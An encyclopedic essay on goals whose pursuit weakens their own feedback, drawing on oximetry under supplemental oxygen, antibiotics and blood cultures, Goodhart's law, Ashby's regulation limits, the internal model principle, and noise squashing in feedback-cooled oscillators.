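# Self-undermining goals: when pursuing a goal disables its own feedback

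## What it means for a goal to disable its own feedback

An agent pursuing a goal usually needs a way to tell how well it is doing, but pursuing certain goals interferes with this. When a doctor gives an antibiotic for a blood infection, the drug makes the laboratory test for that infection less reliable. A person who is afraid of dogs stays away from them and so never learns how many bite. Control engineers, economists, psychologists and philosophers have each studied part of this problem, mostly under different names. Philosophers also speak of self-defeating goals, a wider class that includes any goal whose adoption, setting or disclosure obstructs its own achievement. The narrower problem is how much an agent can still learn about its success while it is trying to succeed.

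### The parts of a feedback loop

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, begins with a household furnace and thermostat, which together have all the parts that matter. Someone chooses a target temperature, or setpoint. The room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity the device is meant to keep at the target. Heat leaks through the walls to the cold air outside, and wind or an open door speeds up the leak. Engineers call such outside influences disturbances.

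A sensor in the thermostat measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the target. The difference is the error. If the room is too cold, the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace burns until the room is slightly warmer than the target. Then the furnace stops, the room cools to slightly below the target, and the cycle starts again. In the textbook's example, the air outside stays at 50°F. At 6 a.m. the target steps up from 55°F to 65°F, and the room's temperature then rises and swings narrowly around 65°F. A furnace on a fixed timer could also heat the room, but engineers would call that open-loop control because no reading would affect when the furnace burned.

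The loop responds to the sensor's reading, which can differ from the true temperature. Every sensor adds some noise, and its position can also skew the reading. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against a kitchen wall with the thermostat on its other side. When dinner bakes on a cold day, the ovens warm the sensor, the furnace stays off and the study gets cold. The thermostat still compares temperatures and switches the furnace correctly, but its reading no longer reflects the temperature in the rest of the house.

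The author notices by being cold. A monitor is any process by which an agent learns whether it is achieving its goal. A simple device has only its sensor, but people often have several monitors, and much depends on whether at least one of them keeps working as they pursue the goal.

### The core case and a test for it

In the core case, pursuing a goal makes the monitor less informative about whether the agent has achieved that goal. Testing for this requires identifying the goal, the monitor and the pursuit, then comparing what the monitor would reveal about the goal with and without the pursuit.

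One example is the use of extra oxygen after surgery. Opioid painkillers can weaken a patient's breathing, and staff watch for this with a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. They also often give extra oxygen to keep the patient safe. When a patient on ordinary air breathes too little, the reading drops. On enriched air, even weak breaths bring in enough oxygen to keep the reading up, while carbon dioxide accumulates in the blood. *Postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression monitoring in the context of supplemental oxygen* (Wen and Fu, 2026) reviews an experiment in which halving the volume of air that anaesthetised patients breathed per minute lowered the reading when they breathed room air, but not when they breathed 25 or 30 per cent oxygen. In a randomised comparison in the recovery room, low readings occurred in 9.0 per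 cent of patients on room air and 2.3 per cent of those on oxygen.

Whether giving oxygen disables the feedback depends on the goal. If the goal is well-oxygenated blood, the oximeter still measures it, although *The oxygen reserve index (ORI)* notes that a saturation close to 100 per cent is no longer informative about further changes in oxygenation. If the goal is adequate breathing, the oximeter is only an indirect monitor, and the treatment breaks the link between breathing and saturation that it relies on. Wen and Fu state explicitly that patients who need oxygen should still get it, but that staff should then expect less from the oximeter.

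Information theory puts a number on the comparison. Write S for the state that matters, here whether the patient is breathing enough, and R for the reading. The entropy H(S) measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about S before looking at the monitor. H(S|R) measures the average uncertainty left after looking. The difference is the mutual information between state and reading:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

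*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a tutorial on the website LessWrong, illustrates the quantity with a random string of five binary digits. An observer starts with five bits of uncertainty about the string. Learning the first two digits leaves three bits of uncertainty, so the observer has gained two bits of information.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half the patients on a ward are breathing too little, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each patient. On room air, the oximeter alarm sounds for 80% of the patients who are breathing too little and for no one else, so it provides about 0.61 bits of information about whether a patient is breathing too little. If the staff give everyone oxygen and everyone's breathing stays the same, the alarm sounds for only 10% of the patients who are breathing too little, and the information it provides falls to about 0.05 bits.

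Mutual information can also decrease for a harmless reason. If a thermostat held a room at exactly 65°F, the reading would carry no information about the temperature, because the temperature would never vary and H(S) would be zero. The decrease is worrying when H(S|R), the uncertainty that remains after looking at the reading, stays high or rises. Even the harmless case is a problem for a device that responds to error, because perfect success would leave it no error to respond to. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby inferred a limit on regulation from this.

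When doctors treat a blood infection with antibiotics, it can be hard to tell whether they are achieving their goal or disabling its feedback. *Use of Antimicrobials for Bloodstream Infections in the Intensive Care Unit* describes 35 patients who had blood cultures taken both before and after they were given antibiotics. Bacteria grew in 20 patients' cultures before treatment and in 9 patients' cultures afterwards. The drug could have been clearing the infection, or it could have been stopping bacteria from growing in the laboratory while the infection continued. A test for bacterial DNA can help distinguish the two. *PCR-based Sepsis@Quick test is superior in comparison with blood culture* reports positive cultures for 27 of 63 untreated patients (43%) and 22 of 81 treated ones (27%), but positive DNA tests for 36 of the 63 (57%) and 47 of the 81 (58%). Antibiotics therefore seem to make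 cultures less likely to detect an infection without affecting the DNA test. This evidence is only suggestive, because the antibiotics were not assigned at random and DNA can outlast the bacteria it came from. Doctors usually deal with the problem by taking cultures before the first dose, which the 2026 guidelines summarised in *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* recommend provided that it does not meaningfully delay treatment.

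Why should an agent care about lost information if the action works anyway? Sometimes it needn't. The LessWrong tutorial contrasts earplugs, which dull noise without sensing it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse. It goes on to explain a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd on how far an action can reduce the uncertainty, or spread, of the state it acts on:

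ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(S;A)

Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy that the agent achieves, ΔH(blind) is the largest reduction possible with an action chosen without observing the state, and I(S;A) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action. Each bit of improvement over the best blind action requires at least one bit of information about the state. If an agent learns about the state only through its reading, its action cannot carry more information about the state than the reading does. Losing feedback therefore limits the agent to roughly what it could do blind, which seriously reduces the headphones' performance but does not affect the earplugs.

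### Two directions

Pursuing a goal can impair monitoring, as in the oxygen example. Monitoring can also impair achievement, as when a person stays awake by repeatedly checking whether they have fallen asleep. People confuse the two because in both cases the agent cannot both achieve the goal and confirm it. But the practical advice for the two cases is nearly opposite. More measurement or a better sensor may help the nurse with the oximeter, but it won't help the insomniac.

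In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein tried to separate the effects of monitoring happiness from those of trying to be happy. Participants listened to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which the researchers picked because listeners might find it hard to say whether they were enjoying it. One group just listened, another tried to feel as happy as possible, a third continually rated its happiness with a slider, and a fourth did both. Monitoring lowered the happiness people reported afterwards. Trying to be happy also did harm, mainly to reported mood, but this is a different kind of failure, in which effort spoils the result whether or not anyone measures it.

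The researchers call these results preliminary, and monitoring with the slider may have made people's reports more accurate without changing their happiness. People who had only listened may have assumed that the music must have cheered them up, while those who had monitored themselves reported their happiness more accurately. An experiment that relies only on people's reports cannot settle this. The same doubt applies to any claim that monitoring changes a state when monitoring is also the only way to observe it.

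Something similar happens in institutions. Strathern (1997), an anthropologist writing about British universities, argued that audit "does more than monitor" and endangers the activity it audits.

### Goodhart's law and ordinary side effects

Strathern's paper is also the source of the popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The original law was narrower and concerned monetary policy. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that central banks in the 1970s targeted measures of money because those measures had predicted other things the banks cared about. Some weakening in these relationships was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but they broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart offered, as a joke, the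 law that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, adds that these regularities are real but fail because they depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The law is now applied well beyond monetary policy, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which pushing on a metric stops helping or starts to do damage.

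Goodhart's law applies when an agent aims at a stand-in for what it wants, but the core case doesn't require a stand-in. A doctor treating sepsis aims at a cure, not a negative culture, yet the antibiotic still makes the culture less reliable as evidence. Aiming at a stand-in also doesn't always deprive the agent of feedback. *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2009) describes a hypothetical police department that wants to solve more violent crimes. It adopts the sub-goal of solving a higher percentage of sex crimes, and pursues it by removing from its list any sex crime still unsolved after three weeks. The percentage rises without any more crimes being solved, but anyone in the department who counts solved cases can see this. The two problems coincide when the corrupted measure was the agent's only monitor, and the on-off test then detects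 the Goodhart failure too.

Ordinary side effects are different because the pursuit damages the state but leaves the monitor working. If a blood-pressure drug raises blood pressure, the cuff reading goes up and the doctor stops the drug. Extra oxygen may both worsen a patient's breathing and mask the problem on the oximeter. Wen and Fu describe a study in which healthy volunteers received the same dose of an opioid at normal and at high oxygen levels. With high oxygen, their breathing weakened more and paused more often, yet the oximeter reading fell less. Wen and Fu consider the masking well supported, but are uncertain whether oxygen further weakens breathing at the low flows that wards normally use.

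### Evaluability

A goal that disables its own feedback loses what the philosophers Edvardsson and Hansson call evaluability. In *When is a goal rational*, they consider a goal good if it helps to bring about its own achievement, and goals do this better when they are precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating. Each property comes in degrees. Precision and evaluability both concern what the agent can know.

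Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, calls a goal end-state evaluable if one can know whether one has achieved it, and progressively evaluable if one can tell how far off it still is. A traveller who wants to reach Geneva by evening needs to recognise Geneva on arrival, and on the way needs to know whether the road leads there and how much of it is left. Knowing one's progress helps one decide whether to carry on, change course or give up, and it may also strengthen the will to continue. Olsson's example of a goal that is not end-state evaluable is cutting an air pollutant to a level far below what instruments can measure.

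In that example, the regulator can track its progress while the pollutant is plentiful, but loses that ability by succeeding. In the cases above, whether a goal can be evaluated depends on how it is pursued as well as on the instruments available, so a goal that anyone could have evaluated beforehand may stop being evaluable once somebody starts work on it.

Such goals aren't necessarily irrational. Olsson writes about truth as the goal of inquiry. The philosopher Richard Rorty rejected that goal, partly because an inquirer cannot tell a true belief from one that is merely well justified. Olsson replies that a goal can be worth having for the effort it inspires, even when nobody can confirm having reached it. Being hard to evaluate is a drawback, but whether a goal is still worth pursuing depends on what else it does and on how the feedback was lost, which can happen in at least six ways.

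| How feedback is lost | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success removes the signal | Good control leaves little error, or pushes the quantity below what the sensor can detect | A pollutant falls below the range of the instruments |
| Sensor error enters the state | The controller acts on a false reading and drives the true value off target | An oven warms the thermostat and the house goes cold |
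| No test is ever run | The agent avoids the one situation that would show whether its belief is right | A person who fears dogs never meets one |
| Watching changes the state | The act of checking disturbs the thing under observation | Checking for sleep keeps a person awake |
| Others react to the use of the signal | People change the behaviour that made the signal informative | A measure of money stops predicting once a central bank targets it |
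| The agent alters its own evidence | The agent acts on the reading and leaves the state alone | In a story that Franklin and colleagues retell, a worker in a nitroglycerin factory, told to keep a reading below 300°, holds the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheats |

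## Regulators that act on error

Ashby (1956) argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that a regulator which acts only on error can never be perfect, because its success cuts off the information it depends on. In Ashby's notation, a disturbance D acts through an environment T to produce an outcome E, which has to stay within acceptable limits. A regulator R also acts on T, and the right action cancels the disturbance.

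A lot depends on how information about D gets to R. When a cat approaches, a mouse can run to its hole before the claws strike, so it reacts to the threat and not to the injury. A water bath with a thermostat can't do this. Someone may be walking over with a cold flask to put in the bath, but nothing reaches the thermostat until the water starts to cool. Ashby's other example is life at high altitude, where a long shortage of oxygen is itself what causes the body to make more red blood cells. In both cases the information takes the long route:

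D → T → E → R

Ashby measures regulation by variety, roughly the number of distinct values a quantity can take. A perfect regulator would hold the outcome to a single value, whatever the disturbance. But an error-controlled regulator gets its information about the disturbance from the outcome. If it came close to perfect regulation, the outcome would hardly vary, and the regulator would have little information to base its corrections on. If the outcome were constant, it would have none. Ashby concludes that any success "can at best be partial".

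Ashby also mentions a short formal proof but doesn't write it out. If two different disturbances led to the same outcome, the regulator would act the same way both times, because its action depends only on the outcome. But Ashby assumes that, for any fixed action, different disturbances produce different outcomes. Two disturbances therefore can't share an outcome, so the outcome has as much variety as the disturbance.

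### Small errors and large ones

By that measure, an error-controlled regulator achieves nothing, even though thermostats work well. This is because variety depends only on the number of distinct values, not on how far apart they are.

Suppose a disturbance would push the controlled variable d units away from its target if nothing pushed back. A controller measures the error e exactly and pushes back with K times that error, where K is the gain. The error that remains is e = d − Ke, which rearranges to

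e = d/(1 + K)

A disturbance of d = 10 leaves an error of 1 with a gain of 9, and 0.1 with a gain of 99. A disturbance of 5 leaves errors of 0.5 and 0.05 with the same gains. Different disturbances still leave different errors, as Ashby's proof requires, but the errors are 10 or 100 times smaller than the disturbances. No finite gain brings the error to zero, because a zero error would produce no push against the disturbance.

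This loop shrinks the error reading without losing any information. Anyone who knows the gain, K, can multiply the error by 1 + K to recover the disturbance. This requires an exact sensor, though, and real sensors add noise that can hide a small error.

Ashby accepts that imperfect regulation is often good enough. A land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and a drink at the halfway point saves its life despite the earlier discomfort. When harm comes in degrees like this, small errors can supply the information that prevents large ones, but error control is useless if the first error is fatal.

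### Sensing the cause instead

The mouse's method has no such limit in principle. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, call it cause-controlled regulation and illustrate it with a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but this response can't start until the blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, nerves in its skin sense the cold and the body responds before any error occurs, so the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and consider the cow's error-controlled reflex only a reserve.

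Cause control works only if the response arrives before the disturbance takes effect. Ashby describes several ways to gain time. Nerve fibres develop sheaths that speed up their signals, some animals develop a sense of smell, and merchants send word by cable so that a port can prepare for a ship with a perishable cargo.

But Conant and Ashby's verdict is too harsh, because cause control does not check whether it has succeeded. Suppose a regulator senses a disturbance of 10 and pushes back with exactly 10. If a fault then halves the strength of every push, an error of 5 remains and the regulator does not detect it. In the error-controlled loop with a gain of 99, the same fault raises the error only from 0.1 to about 0.2. The cow's reserve reflex therefore also protects it against mistakes in the faster system. An agent that acts only on causes may perform well while everything works, but it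 cannot tell when its actions stop working.

### A controller with memory

Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator's action depends only on the present outcome. Many controllers also keep a running total of past errors, a method that engineers call integral control. Let x(t) be the error at step t and u(t) the controller's action, and suppose that

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + d

u(t+1) = u(t) − 0.3x(t+1)

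Half of each error carries over to the next step, and the action and the disturbance add to it. The controller then adjusts its action by 0.3 times the new error, in the opposite direction. If the disturbance is a constant 10 and both x and u start at zero, the loop goes through these values:

| Step | Error x | Action u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | −6.6 |
| 3 | 9.4 | −9.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | −11.5 |
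| 8 | −1.6 | −10.3 |
| 12 | 0.2 | −9.8 |
| 20 | 0.0 | −10.0 |

The action stops changing only when the error is zero, and the error stays at zero only when u = −d. Without control, the error would settle at 20. With a controller that has no memory and applies −k times the present error, it would settle at 10/(0.5 + k). The gain k must stay below 1.5, because above that the error swings more and more widely. The settled error is therefore always above 5. Acting on the running total removes the error completely with a much gentler response.

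Once the loop has settled, the error reading is zero whether the disturbance is 10, 5 or −3. The reading no longer shows the size of the disturbance, but the action stored in the controller's memory does. This loss is harmless because a zero reading still means that the controlled variable is on target.

Integral control is consistent with Ashby if an outcome is a whole sequence of values, which he allows, because the sequences still differ between disturbances, starting with a first error equal to d. It would refute him if the outcome meant only the final error, which is now the same for every constant disturbance. The stored action is −0.3 times the sum of all past errors, so it can reach −10 only after the errors have added up to about 33.3. The controller still gets its information from errors, but if the disturbance is constant, it needs no more once the stored action cancels the disturbance.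 A stronger adjustment would reduce the total error, but raising the factor from 0.3 to above 3 would make the loop swing ever more widely instead of settling.

This works because the past disturbance predicts the next one. Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that take advantage of constraints in the sequence of inputs. A constant disturbance is the most constrained sequence possible. If d instead took an independent random value at every step, with an average of zero, memory of old values would be useless. The controller above would then increase the variance of the error to 1.48 times that of the disturbance, compared with 1.33 times with the controller switched off. The lowest achievable figure is 1, because each new disturbance affects the error before the controller can respond to it.

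### The internal model principle

Integral control is the simplest case of a more general result. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) proves that, for linear systems, a regulator needs feedback from the regulated variable to keep working when some of the system's parameters change slightly. It also needs a model, inside the loop, of the dynamic structure of the disturbances and of any moving target it has to follow.

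Here, "model" means only that the controller's memory reproduces how the disturbance behaves over time; the size comes from the errors. A constant disturbance obeys the rule d(t+1) = d(t), and the controller above follows the same rule, u(t+1) = u(t), when the error is zero. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, describes such a subsystem as producing a "best guess" of the outside input from how far the output is from zero. For a sine-wave disturbance, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

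Sontag's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which moves towards or away from chemicals around it. When the concentration of a chemical changes, the activity of the enzymes that control the bacterium's motors also changes, then returns to its usual level even if the new concentration persists. In the model that Sontag analyses, the total concentration of receptors, bound and unbound, grows at a rate equal to the deviation in activity, so it is a running total of the error.

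The principle covers persistent disturbances that follow a known rule, such as constant ones or waves of a known frequency. A disturbance that follows some other rule leaves a lasting error. If d in the example grew by 0.3 at every step, the stored action would lag behind it, and the error would settle at 1. A second running total could remove that error but would make the controller more complicated. If a wave's frequency is unknown, the controller has to learn it, which is a harder problem.

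Even when the rule is right, the controller needs an error to detect that a disturbance has started or changed in size. Suppose d jumps from 10 to 14 after the loop has settled. The stored action still cancels only 10, so the next error is 4. Sontag makes it a condition of the theorem that sudden changes in the input show up in the output. The theorem needs some such condition, because a system whose output was zero for every input would regulate perfectly and contain no model. Engineers would often like such a system. Sontag points out that, ideally, a driver using cruise control wouldn't notice a change in the slope of the road.

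*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a more abstract version that does not depend on linear equations. It defines error feedback to mean that the outside world drives the controller only when the system is off target. While regulation is perfect, the controller runs on its own, and under certain further conditions its changing states exactly copy those of the outside world. Wonham compares this to the Mississippi pilot who taught Mark Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one he saw.

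Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) give a similar account in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, treating the controller as though it held beliefs about its environment and updated them on evidence. Under perfect regulation, these beliefs change over time and track the environment, but incoming readings do not affect them. The paper treats this as a very simple case of belief updating. As in the situation Ashby described, no information comes through the channel, but here the regulator needs none unless the environment stops behaving as its beliefs predict.

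### Whether every good regulator is a model

Conant and Ashby made a more sweeping claim in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". They considered a system with states S and a regulator with actions R, which together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). They proved that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function h of the system's states, mapping S to R.

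The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one would reduce the entropy of Z, so the regulator would not have been optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only if all the responses lead to the same outcome. The simplest optimal regulator always uses one of them, which makes its action a function of the state.

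The good regulator theorem is much weaker than the title of the original paper suggests. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that it covers only some good regulators, since one that varied its responses needlessly could do equally well. The mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions can also be constant, so the "model" can be a single action that the regulator takes whatever happens. And the theorem judges a regulator by the entropy of its outcomes, which measures consistency rather than closeness to a target, so a regulator that held every room at 40°C would score perfectly.

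*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares Conant and Ashby's theorem with the internal model principle. In the theorem, the model is a function from states to actions, whereas in the internal model principle it is a part of the controller that reproduces the environment's dynamics. A lookup table would therefore count as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, but generally not in the sense used by the internal model principle.

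An ordinary thermostat seems to fall outside Conant and Ashby's theorem. The proof allows the regulator to respond differently to each state of the system, S. If S is the weather, a thermostat can't do that, because it senses only the room's temperature. That temperature is the outcome, Z, and it depends in turn on what the thermostat has been doing. The proof doesn't include such a loop. Conant and Ashby say that their theorem applies equally well to error control, but in their version of error control the information reaches the regulator through S.

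One reply is to divide time into steps and treat the room's present temperature as S and its next temperature as Z. Even if the theorem then applies, it establishes little, because even a badly designed thermostat's action is a function of the temperature it senses. The integral controller's action is not a function of the disturbance until the loop has settled. In the table above, the same disturbance of 10 goes with an action of −3 at the first step and −11.5 at the fifth. Still, the broader reading of the theorem persists. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues that containing a model is not enough to make a system conscious, assumes that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense".

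Virgo and colleagues keep the slogan but change what it means to have a model. They start with the joint states of an agent and its environment, and mark some of these as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one non-empty set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once in it. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's states in that set as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it there. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently. After each action and reading, they still include every possibility the evidence leaves open, though they may also include some it rules out.

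Suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 20°C or below and off at 23°C or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts at 20°C with the heater on, the temperature will cycle between 20°C and 23°C indefinitely. The room is always between 20°C and 22°C while the heater is on, and between 21°C and 23°C while it is off. The thermostat's only memory is whether the heater is on, and an observer can ascribe these ranges to it as its beliefs about the temperature.

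The theorem covers thermostats and agents that see only part of their environment, although Virgo and colleagues prove it only for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It is this general because it allows the model to be trivial. For example, a doorstop regulates a door, and an observer can attribute to the doorstop a single belief, that the door is where it should be, which never changes in response to new information. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator must begin by building a model.

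An agent can't use beliefs of this kind to detect failure. The set that defines them contains only good states, so whenever the agent has a coherent belief, it believes that its goal is being met. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15°C, the thermostat switches the heater on, but the belief that corresponds to the heater being on is still that the room is between 20°C and 22°C.

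## Sensors inside the feedback loop

With an exact sensor, raising the gain always brings the controlled variable closer to its target. If the sensor makes errors, raising the gain still brings the reading closer to the target, but past a certain point it moves the controlled variable further away.

### The loop with a noisy sensor

As before, let x be the true distance from the target, d the disturbance and K the gain. The sensor now adds an error n, so its reading is y = x + n. The controller has only the reading to work with, so it pushes back with K times the reading:

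x = d − K(x + n)

Collecting the terms in x gives

x = (d − Kn)/(1 + K)

and adding n to both sides gives

y = (d + n)/(1 + K)

A high gain makes the reading small whatever d and n are. It also shrinks the effect of the disturbance on x, but the sensor's error still shifts x by almost n in the opposite direction, because Kn/(1 + K) is nearly n. Suppose a disturbance would make a room 10 degrees too warm, and the thermostat reads 5 degrees too high. With a gain of 99, the room ends up 4.85 degrees too cold, while the thermostat shows it 0.15 degrees too warm. The controller has cooled the room until the cold nearly cancels the sensor's error in the reading.

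Suppose d and n vary independently around zero, with variances (average squared sizes) of 100 and 25. The variance of the true value is (100 + 25K²)/(1 + K)², and the variance of the reading is 125/(1 + K)². Engineers call a sensor in-loop if its reading drives the action, and out-of-loop if it does not. The last column of the table adds an out-of-loop sensor with an independent error, also of variance 25.

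| Gain | True variance | In-loop reading | Out-of-loop reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| 1 | 31.25 | 31.25 | 56.25 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 9 | 21.25 | 1.25 | 46.25 |
| 99 | 24.5 | 0.0125 | 49.5 |

The true variance is lowest at a gain of 4, the ratio of the two variances. At higher gains, it rises towards 25, the variance of the sensor's error, while the in-loop reading of the variance keeps falling. At a gain of 99, the in-loop reading understates the true variance almost 2,000-fold. The out-of-loop reading always overstates the true variance by 25, but it rises when the true variance rises.

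At the best gain, the in-loop reading has no correlation with the true deviation. If the correlation were positive, a higher gain would reduce the error, and if it were negative, a lower gain would. If d and n follow normal distributions, the mutual information between the true value and the reading falls from about 1.2 bits with the controller off to zero at a gain of 4. When a controller makes the best possible use of a noisy sensor, the sensor's reading is therefore useless for judging the remaining error.

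Yet an observer who knows the gain and both variances can estimate x equally well at every gain, with a remaining variance of 20. Multiplying the reading by 1 + K recovers d + n, which is what the sensor would have shown with the controller off. In *Active feedback cooling of a SiN membrane resonator by electrostatic actuation*, Borrielli, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) likewise point out that feedback cannot make the measurement of a vibrating membrane's position any more accurate, because a fixed mathematical relation links the records with and without feedback.

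The in-loop readings are not enough to determine the two variances. If the disturbance had a variance of 25 and the sensor's error a variance of 100, the readings would look the same at every gain, but at a gain of 99 the true variance would be 98 instead of 24.5. More such readings would never show which case was real. That requires separate knowledge of the sensor or a second sensor outside the loop.

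### Noise squashing

Physicists run into this problem when they cool small mechanical oscillators. Heat keeps any tiny beam or membrane vibrating, and the strength of one pattern of vibration can serve as a temperature for that pattern alone. To lower it, physicists measure the motion and apply a force that opposes the velocity, as friction would. They call this feedback cooling or cold damping. In theory, it changes the temperature from T₀ to T, where

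T/T₀ = (1 + g²/SNR)/(1 + g)

Here g is the feedback gain and SNR is the ratio of thermal motion to sensor noise at the oscillator's natural frequency, before feedback. The g² term is heating, which occurs because the feedback force turns sensor noise into real motion.

*Feedback cooling of a cantilever's fundamental mode below 5 mK* (Poggio, Degen and colleagues, 2007) tested this on a silicon beam 120 micrometres long and 0.1 micrometres thick. A laser interferometer measured the beam's position, and a piezoelectric element pushed against its motion. Feedback cooled the vibration from 2.2 kelvin to 2.9 millikelvin, close to the theoretical minimum of 2.6 millikelvin. Raising the gain beyond that point warmed the vibration again.

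In runs that started at 4.2 kelvin, the highest gains pushed the measured vibration below the sensor's own noise level. This effect, called noise squashing, occurred because the feedback was shaking the beam in a way that cancelled the sensor noise in the reading. At lower gains, the team could find the temperature by subtracting the noise level from the measured vibration, but at the highest gains this would have given a temperature below absolute zero.

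Poggio and colleagues recovered the true motion by fitting the equations of the whole loop to the in-loop data. This fails in the static example above, but it can work for an oscillator because thermal motion is concentrated around the natural frequency while sensor noise is spread evenly over nearby frequencies, so the shape of the spectrum helps to separate them. The result still depends on the equations being right.

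Lee, McRae and colleagues (2009), in *Cooling and control of a cavity opto-electromechanical system*, checked the equations with a second sensor. Earlier experiments on such devices had used one in-loop detector both to cool the oscillator and to measure its temperature. Lee and colleagues shone two lasers of different wavelengths into a silica ring 60 micrometres across, at room temperature, and used only one of them for feedback. Measured with the out-of-loop laser, the vibration's temperature fell to a minimum of 58 kelvin at a gain of 8, then rose as the gain increased further. The predicted minimum was 53 kelvin. The temperature inferred from the in-loop laser kept falling with increasing gain and eventually dropped below absolute zero, which is physically impossible.

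Later experiments cooled oscillators much further. In *Cold Damping of an Optically Levitated Nanoparticle to micro-Kelvin Temperatures*, Tebbenjohanns, Frimmer and colleagues (2018) held a silica bead 136 nanometres wide in a laser beam. They used the light it scattered forwards for feedback and the light it scattered backwards as an independent check. The lowest temperature the independent detector measured was 100 microkelvin. At three times the feedback gain that gave this temperature, the in-loop signal, from the forward-scattered light, had dropped below its noise level even though the bead was getting hotter.

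So close to absolute zero, it is more natural to count phonons, the equal steps in which a vibration gains or loses energy. At its coldest, the bead had about 16 on average. *Quantum control of a nanoparticle optically levitated in cryogenic free space* (Tebbenjohanns, Mattana and colleagues, 2021) reports about 0.65 for a similar bead in a colder and better vacuum. Two methods based on the out-of-loop detector gave 0.66 and 0.64, and a full model of the loop fitted to the in-loop data gave 0.65. In-loop data can therefore give the right answer if the loop is modelled correctly. *Measurement-based quantum control of mechanical motion* (Rossi, Mason and colleagues, 2018) uses such a model for its lower figure of 0.29 phonons in a millimetre-sized membrane. The model's noise levels agreed with independent calculations to within a few per cent.

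Squashing also occurs with sensors that don't use lasers. *Feedback cooling of cantilever motion using a quantum point contact transducer* (2012) reports it with a detector that measures an electric current, where the noise comes from electrons. *Optical Interferometric Readout of a Magnetically Levitated Superconducting Microsphere* (2025) describes the same dip below the noise level for a larger object, a levitated sphere weighing micrograms, once the gain passes its best value. *Noise-aware derivative feedback of a harmonic oscillator under quantum-limited position measurement* (2026) derives the same trade-off for sensors whose only noise is what quantum mechanics requires.

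A feedback loop that steadies a laser's brightness can make the light inside the loop look less noisy than shot noise, the natural randomness in the arrival of photons. But *Enhancing sideband cooling by feedback-controlled light* (2017) points out that the light leaving such a loop is noisier than shot noise. Engineers therefore test the light outside the loop. *CHRONOS Science Program* (2026), which describes a design for a gravitational-wave detector, reports that feedback cut fluctuations in laser brightness by 20 to 30 decibels above 10 hertz, and that a measurement outside the loop confirmed the reduction.

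A second sensor isn't always available. Hall and Kuns (2024), in *True and apparent motion of optomechanical resonators*, analyse feedback cooling of the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO, where an earlier experiment had cooled a 10-kilogram mode of motion to 11 phonons. In their model, the mirrors' true motion can only be inferred from the readout, so they add up the noise in the true and apparent motion separately. Each noise source affects the two differently, and a setting that improves one can be useless for the other. For example, filtering the light to make the detector more sensitive to gravitational waves does not help keep the mirrors still.

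A controller can also avoid the excess heating by weighting each reading according to its reliability. A Kalman filter does this by combining the readings with a mathematical model of how the object moves. *Real-time optimal quantum control of mechanical motion at room temperature* (2020) reports using one to cool a levitated particle to 0.56 phonons. In the static example, the equivalent is to stop raising the gain at 4.

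### Measurement back-action

In squashing, the sensor's error does harm only because a controller acts on it. Measurement can also disturb an object directly, even if nobody uses the result, an effect physicists call measurement back-action. For example, they locate a levitated bead by bouncing light off it, and each photon gives the bead a small, random kick. Brighter light gives a more precise position but more kicks.

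Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets the exchange rate. If a measurement fixes an object's position to within Δx, it leaves the momentum uncertain by at least roughly ħ/Δx, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For an object of mass m, that makes the position uncertain by tħ/(mΔx) after a time t. *Achieving Sub-Zeptonewton Force Sensitivity and Spin-Motion Entanglement in Levitated Diamond* (2026) sets this equal to the original imprecision to find the best compromise, the standard quantum limit:

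Δx = √(ħt/m)

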